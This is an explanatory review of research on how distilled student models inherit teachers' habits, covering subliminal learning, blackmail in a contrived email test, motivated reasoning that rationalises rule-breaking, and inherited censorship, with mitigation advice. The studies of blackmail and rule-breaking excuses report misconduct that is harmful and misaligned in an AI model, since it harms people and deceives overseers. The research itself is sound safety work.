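A model trained on a judge's ratings doesn't always pick up the judge's preferences. Zephyr-Beta was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings, yet in Zhang and colleagues' formatting test it usually rejected the version with emojis, which GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured. GPT-4 Turbo is newer than the GPT-4 that made the ratings, so their preferences may differ. The rated answers, from 2023, may also have contained too few emojis for the ratings to convey a preference about them, since ratings can pass on only the preferences that the training pairs bring out.

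### How far does style travel?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models did little or no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and ability that the training answers didn't cover well.

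Imitation training transferred ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the 13-billion-parameter model did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on the most imitation data. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched in this way 83% of the time. The raters apparently mistook a confident, well-organised style for accuracy, and the same mistake is a likely way for such a style to earn reward in the first place.

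This result shows that style takes relatively little data to copy, so a hobbyist's small dataset may give a model an assistant's manner without giving it the assistant's knowledge. Developers now routinely use distillation with far more data to improve reasoning, although the result is sometimes quoted as if distillation could transfer only style.

To test how recognisable these habits are, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek) had written an answer (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still about 90% when another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, but fell to just under 60% when the answers had been summarised. Shuffling the words in an answer left its source largely recognisable, so much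 of what distinguishes the assistants is their word choice.

The researchers also tested student models, which are trained on another model's output. A classifier could easily distinguish the official chat versions of a Llama and a Gemma model. When the researchers instead trained the two base models on the same ChatGPT-written conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 60%, where chance is 50%. The shared training data had removed most of the difference between the two students, though some difference from the base models remained. This is good evidence that a teacher's style can replace the style a model would otherwise have had, but it concerns overall style and doesn't trace any single phrase from teacher to student.

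Claims about single phrases are mostly anecdotal. Users often say that some open model "sounds like Claude", and Lambert cites the remark that Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude to illustrate how people use the word "distil". In December 2024, users posted screenshots of DeepSeek-V3 identifying itself as ChatGPT. It could have learned this from training on ChatGPT's answers or from pretraining on web pages that quote them.

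Peng and colleagues (2026) found that all five commercial assistants in their study used the Mandarin "not X, but Y" more often than any open checkpoint did. This is a reason for caution about assuming that open models generally copy commercial assistants' verbal habits, since copying would probably produce more overlap. However, the study wasn't designed to test inheritance, and the open models may have learned from older assistants that used the construction less. A proper test would train the same base model with and without one assistant's answers, then count that assistant's characteristic phrases in both versions.

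### The number-sequence experiment

In all these cases, a careful reader could find the habit in the teacher's answers or choices. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can also acquire a preference from text that seems unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers' main experiment began with a model whose system prompt said that it loved owls. This model continued short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and asked it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

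Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that with GPT-4.1 as the starting model, the student of an owl-loving teacher chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student of a neutral teacher. The quotation in the headline comes from a student whose teacher was malicious. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent version of the malicious-teacher experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. After a student was trained on a malicious teacher's numbers, 29.55% of its answers counted as misaligned.

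The numbers must contain some trace of the owl prompt. Liu and colleagues define the trace in a sequence *y* as the amount by which the owl prompt raises its log-probability:

$$G(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \log P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The average of *G* over sequences that the owl-loving teacher wrote is exactly the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it is above zero whenever the prompt changes the numbers at all. A single sequence gives very little evidence, and some point the wrong way. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the strength of the trace in one example correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far that example moved the student towards the trait. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by strength of trace and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation across groups was 0.77 to 0.85. Some increase was inevitable because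 averaging over a group reduces noise, but the result is consistent with a weak signal that builds up over many examples. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

### Why would numbers teach a love of owls?

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for the case where teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step to reduce some loss *L*, for example by learning to prefer owls:

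$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then sees an unrelated input and adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output changes with each weight. The two outputs differ by about *J*Δ_T, so one step of size η on the squared error changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

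The effect on the student's own owl loss is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\le\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, whatever its subject, either strengthens the student's preference for owls or has no effect on it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, only the first of which affects its preference for owls, and the teacher's training raised that weight by 1. On one number prompt, the output rises by 0.2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. The teacher's output is then 0.2 higher than the student's, and with η = 1, training changes the student's weights by 0.04 and 0.2. On another prompt, where the second weight has the opposite effect, the changes are 0.04 and −0.2. The changes to the second weight cancel out, while the small changes to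 the first add up and strengthen the student's preference for owls.

A student with different starting weights might have the same gap to close, but its output *falls* by 0.2 per unit of the first weight. Closing the gap then moves that weight by −0.04, away from owls. When the student and teacher don't share starting weights, each prompt can push the student toward or away from owls, so the pushes no longer reliably add up.

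Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, prove a version of this for a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still becomes much better than chance at recognising digits, because both kinds of output use the same inner layers. Li and colleagues also show that the one-step argument's strict guarantee does not hold over many steps, because both networks' weights drift and examples interfere with each other, but part of the push in the right direction remains.

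The argument also doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student gained almost no preference for cats. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of its new preference disappeared.

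The vector makes the model talk about cats, and it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways that have no meaning and differ from model to model. A student model with the same weights can learn the vector from these shifts, which makes it talk about cats too. In a model with different weights, the same shifts may not correspond to anything in particular.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this idea by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the numbers encoded something meaningful about the animal. The noise apparently added accidental connections between numbers and animals, which gave the student more to learn from as long as it shared them.

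### How similar do the two models have to be?

Tang and colleagues varied the similarity between teacher and student, using small Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Some pairs started pretraining from the same random weights, some saw the pretraining data in the same order, and some had neither in common. They counted a student as a success if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers did.

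| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain in preference among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row is far above what chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require a shared start. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which gives a condition that guarantees transfer but doesn't rule out transfer without it. But the gap between 35.3 and 0.8 points is very large, and it understates the difference because the medians leave out the failures. Sharing only the random start helped a little in Pythia and not at all in the OLMo models that the researchers also tested. In practice, transfer depends on whether the student starts as a copy of the same *trained* model.

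Some of the transfer between different Pythia models may come from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo the range was 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

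Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends heavily on LoRA's rank, which limits how complex a change the added matrices can make. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they removed Qwen's usual system prompt, which reduced the rank 32 figure to 12.9%.

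Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential, at least in a very small model. Results for Llama 3.1 conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning, whereas some of Hadley and Gultepe's students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe tuned their training settings separately for each model, which may explain some of the difference. Even if the effect depended on LoRA, it would still matter for local models because so many people use LoRA to tune them.

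These experiments mostly concern favourite animals rather than flattery or padding, which are visible in a teacher's ordinary answers anyway. Hidden transfer is most likely when teacher and student descend from the same trained model, as they often do within one company. For example, DeepSeek distils its specialist models into its final one, and OpenAI reuses rollouts as SFT data. Llama and Claude don't share a starting model, so a Llama model trained on Claude's answers is much more likely to pick up habits from the wording of those answers.

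## Does filtering the training data keep inherited habits out?

Developers can try to stop a student model from picking up a habit from the wording of its teacher's answers by deleting the answers that show it, as OpenAI did with creature words. But researchers at Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that filtering SFT data "frequently works surprisingly poorly". They had much more success when they kept the relevant prompts and used another model's answers to them.

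### Three habits of Gemini

The team studied three habits that Google's Gemini already has after SFT, before any RL. The first is negative emotion. Gemini expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, and an AI grader scored the intensity from 0 to 10. The second is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The team gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed disbelief. The third is blackmail in a contrived test, in which a model that handles a fictional company's email learns of an executive's affair and can use it as leverage.

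The study examines how a habit passes from one model to the next, not how the habit began. Gemini's SFT answers may come partly from models that had been through RL, but nobody has traced these habits to a reward model.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts at random from the SFT data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, and trained a separate copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each of four sets of answers to them. Two older open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written the original set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. Because the prompts were the same each time, any difference between the trained copies had to come from the answers.

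Date confusion and blackmail varied with the teacher. Both persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and largely disappeared in the one trained on Olmo's original answers. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low where their teachers did. However, the students were less confused about the date than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so they weren't simply copying their teachers' rates.

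A low blackmail rate can also mean that a model is too weak to notice the opportunity. This is probably why the finished Olmo model hardly ever blackmails, but it doesn't fully explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. After training on Olmo's answers, Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, and it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

By contrast, negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's, and it then hardly depended on which model had written the answers. Some of it may come from pretraining, since Gemini's base model became much more negative than Olmo's after training on the same Olmo data.

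### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The researchers next mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's. When they chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. The results for blackmail were noisier, and it seemed to require fewer Gemini answers.

They then chose prompts by subject. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. Swapping answers on the 540 prompts where either answer involved roleplay had the same effects on blackmail. But deleting these prompts instead of replacing their answers changed almost nothing.

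A weighted average shows how deletion can fail where replacement works. Suppose that a student's tendency to doubt the date is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *h_i* is 1 if Gemini answered prompt *i* and 0 if the answer is Olmo's, and *w_i* is how strongly that example affects the behaviour. Give each of the 734 date prompts a weight of 50 and each of the other 9,266 a weight of 1. The weights are invented, but they produce the right pattern.

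| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | Calculated rate | Date confusion in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | 100% | Present |
| Deleted | Gemini's | 100% | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | 20% | Removed |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | 80% | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's | 0% | Still absent |

Deleting the date prompts removes their weight from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the outcome depends on Gemini's other answers. Replacing the answers to those prompts keeps that weight and makes it count against the habit.

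The formula assumes that Gemini's answers to unrelated prompts carry a little of the habit, but it doesn't explain why. It also fits blackmail less well, because almost every replacement the researchers tried affected blackmail. In one run, they used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, and blackmail still increased. These prompts all came from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each of them.

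The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that student models learn this readiness. If so, a filter for blackmail would miss the examples that teach it. The researchers found the connection to roleplay by guessing which categories might be relevant and testing them.

Searching for the individual examples that cause a habit could also fail. Standard methods for tracing a behaviour to training data estimate the effect of removing a few examples. When any large enough part of the data can produce the habit, removing a few examples makes no difference, so none of them looks responsible.

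### The same experiments with open models

Other people can't retrain Gemini, but Arthur Conmy repeated much of the work with models that anyone can download. These experiments used 20,000 prompts like those in Olmo 3's SFT data, and the teacher and student always came from different model families.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses distress unusually easily, and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. An AI grader removed the 1,011 examples in which it detected any negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, more than a student trained on Llama's answers. Combining several passes of the grader removed nearly twice as many examples (1,988) but lowered the average only to 0.63.

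These scores are low, and most of the emotional answers were mild. The result seems to conflict with the finding that negative emotion in Gemini 3 Flash hardly depended on the teacher. Gemma 3 may be a much more negative teacher than the ones in the Google study. Conmy's grader also scored only the most negative passage in each reply, which may make it more sensitive to occasional outbursts.

The blackmail experiment gave the clearest comparison of deletion and replacement. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmails almost every time in this test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model from Nvidia. Conmy identified 844 prompts related to roleplay (4.2% of the total) and either deleted them or had the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B answer them instead.

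| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Same, with roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Same, with roleplay prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

Replacement removed about four-fifths of the increase. To account for this under the weighted average above, each roleplay prompt would have to count about 100 times as much as any other prompt. That estimate is rough because Qwen blackmails 2% of the time. The rate for Gemma's unfiltered answers pools three training runs that ranged from 21% to 31%, so the tiny difference between the second and third rows is not meaningful.

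The same habit did not pass to the Qwen base model, which blackmailed in 0% to 1% of tests after training on Gemma's answers. A base model may not be good enough at reasoning and using tools to carry out the blackmail, but Conmy doubts this explanation because both students used the tools inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario. Llama 3.2 3B didn't pick up the habit either, but it often produced gibberish in this test, so its result is weak evidence about transfer.

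Conmy's last experiment tested censorship instead of date confusion, which none of the available teachers seemed to have. Qwen3.5-9B actively denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen massacre. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though Conmy had removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 answers, so a filter for the subject had almost nothing to remove.

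Conmy then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's denials rose to 48% when the answers to these prompts came from Qwen, and fell to about 5% when they came from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects. The new prompts made up only about 3% of the data, but they covered the same subjects as the test. The student might still answer as Qwen does on subjects they didn't cover.

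### Which explanations remain?

Google DeepMind started with seven explanations for why deletion might fail. The table shows how they look after both sets of experiments.

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the habit, whatever the SFT data | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, which changed with the answers. May explain some negative emotion |
| Some prompts cause the habit, whoever answers them | Same |
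| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Subliminal learning | Weakened, because habits passed between models with different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as Gemini does in its pretraining data | Weakened, because the three habits behaved differently |
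| The filter misses mild examples of the habit | Open |
| The remaining answers suggest a character that would also have the habit | Open, with mild support |

Subliminal learning is hard to rule out completely. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained only on harmless data still picked up a trait that the researchers had induced in their teachers. But Tang and colleagues found only a very small effect between models with different starting weights, so subliminal learning is unlikely to have raised Nemotron's blackmail rate fivefold.

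Conmy tested the explanation about identity by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names from the training data. The Qwen student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as negative as before, so it evidently didn't have to identify as Gemma to behave like it.

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. Both predict that a habit will grow gradually as the share of the teacher's answers rises, which is how date confusion grew. Negative emotion could well come from mild examples. Of the 977 extra answers that the repeated grading removed, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, and many others may be too mild for any grader to notice.

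In the censorship experiment, the examples that the filter missed would have to be of a different kind, because the training data contained almost nothing about China. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. A student model could learn a cautious, pro-government manner from them and apply it to China. That would be fairly ordinary generalisation, but it's also close to learning a character, so the distinction between the two may matter less in practice than in theory.

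### A habit that came from reward training

Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher whose habit, unlike those of the teachers above, could be traced to a reward. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained with RL to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes. When a rule required the guaranteed option, the model sometimes chose the gamble anyway and gave a plausible-sounding excuse. This is called motivated reasoning because the conclusion comes before the reasons.

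Koghuashvili trained students on the teacher's reasoning and final answers, using only SFT. The students also learned to rationalise breaking the rule. This happened with students built on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The Qwen student started from the same weights as the teacher, so subliminal learning could have contributed to its result, but the other two started from different weights.

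The main experiment compared three kinds of training data. The first consisted of dilemmas in which the rule required the guaranteed option. The second was 10% such dilemmas and 90% everyday tasks. In the third, either option was allowed, so no answer could break a rule. The habit could transfer even from the third kind, and a filter for rule-breaking would have kept all of that data.

The cause may have been visible in the text, however. The teacher favoured gambles, so its answers to the permitted dilemmas probably favoured them too. A student could learn that preference from the answers and then generate justifications for breaking any rule that conflicted with it. A filter for violations would miss the preference, but comparing the answers with the original Qwen's might reveal it.

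This experiment gives stronger evidence than the Gemini experiments do that SFT can carry a reward-trained habit into another developer's model. However, researchers chose the preference it rewarded, so it didn't test whether SFT can also carry over a preference that a reward model learned by mistake from people's choices.

### A case where censorship did not pass

The company CTGT found no inherited censorship in a student of DeepSeek V4 Flash trained on financial reasoning data (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). The student was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

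The test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairs help distinguish a model that avoids all difficult subjects from one that specifically avoids those sensitive in China. Four AI judges from different companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted the score on the matched question from the score on the China question.

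On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, DeepSeek's answers scored 45.45 points higher when the question concerned China. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.43 points before training and −1.39 afterwards. The trained model was therefore slightly less selective than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other 76 pairs were about economic events, such as bank failures, which would matter more to a financial company. Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 points. GPT-OSS's gap was between 2.5 and 4 points both before and after training, so DeepSeek's answers don't seem to have caused it.

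CTGT sells AI models and promotes its own in the same article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe. It has published the questions, judging instructions and code, which makes the claim easier to check. Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, is misleading, because CTGT found that one student model hadn't inherited DeepSeek's censorship but didn't remove any from DeepSeek itself.

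This doesn't contradict Conmy's result. Conmy trained a small base model on general conversation, and that model had no settled way of answering questions about China. GPT-OSS-120B had already gone through OpenAI's post-training, and its new training data covered finance, which has little to do with Tiananmen. The breadth of the data seems a likelier explanation than the earlier post-training, since Nemotron had also been post-trained and still learned to blackmail from Gemma's answers to general prompts. Nobody has varied the two factors separately, so this remains a guess. CTGT tested only for censorship, so the student may still have picked up DeepSeek's way of writing or reasoning about finance.

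### What can someone training a local model do?

The simplest precaution is to test possible teachers before collecting any answers. For date confusion and blackmail, students tended to behave like their teachers, so a teacher without the habit is safer than one whose answers need filtering. Knowing which company made the teacher doesn't reliably predict what a student will inherit. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers trained the base version of Olmo 3 32B on different models' answers and asked it what it was. It identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers, but training on GPT-5.5's answers had little effect.

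The same experiment shows that a model's claims about its ancestry are unreliable. The Olmo model identified itself as GPT 25.6% of the time before it was trained on human-written answers and 45.5% of the time afterward. A local model that identifies itself as ChatGPT may therefore never have been trained on ChatGPT's answers during SFT.

If the best available teacher has an unwanted habit, the developer should keep the related prompts and get another model to answer them. The hard part is knowing which prompts are related. The obvious prompts were the related ones for date confusion, but for blackmail the related prompts involved roleplay in general. A developer can test a few categories by replacing the answers in each and retraining. If the data contains hardly any relevant prompts, it may help to write some, as Conmy did for China.

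Deletion may still work for an overused word such as "goblin", because a text search can find every use of it, while a grader can't be sure of finding every faint trace of distress. But if the remaining answers are still whimsical, a student model trained on them could learn the habit of using odd metaphors and apply it to another creature.

Replacing answers can also weaken the student. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training Qwen models on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 made them less capable, although both teachers are stronger models. The researchers predict substantial losses even when teacher and student are equally good. It therefore makes sense to replace only the answers that matter and to test the student's ordinary abilities before and after.

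Developers may not need another company's model to teach a narrow skill. Yu and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS on its own corrected reasoning, and it did as well on financial questions as the version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. CTGT promotes a model built with this method, so an independent test would be useful.

Developers can also correct a habit after it has appeared. The American company Nous Research retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens to reduce its political censorship. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in the company's own evaluation. Nous calls the cost insignificant compared with the scale of pretraining. It concludes that one round of fine-tuning can change the values of any open model, but results from one model and one kind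 of bias can't establish that.

Whichever filtering method the developer uses, they have to test the finished student in the situations where the habit would appear. Reading the training data isn't enough, as the four flagged answers in the China experiment show. The most informative comparison is with a second student trained on the same prompts but with another teacher's answers. If only the first student has the habit, its teacher's answers are probably the cause, but if both have it, the prompts or the base model are more likely causes.

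Such a control can be cheap. In Conmy's negative emotion experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and training cost about $30, although filtering with a strong AI grader cost extra. Testing takes about a hundred answers to have a 95% chance of catching a habit that appears in 3% of them. Training more than one student also helps, since Conmy's three Nemotron runs differed by up to ten percentage points with the same data.
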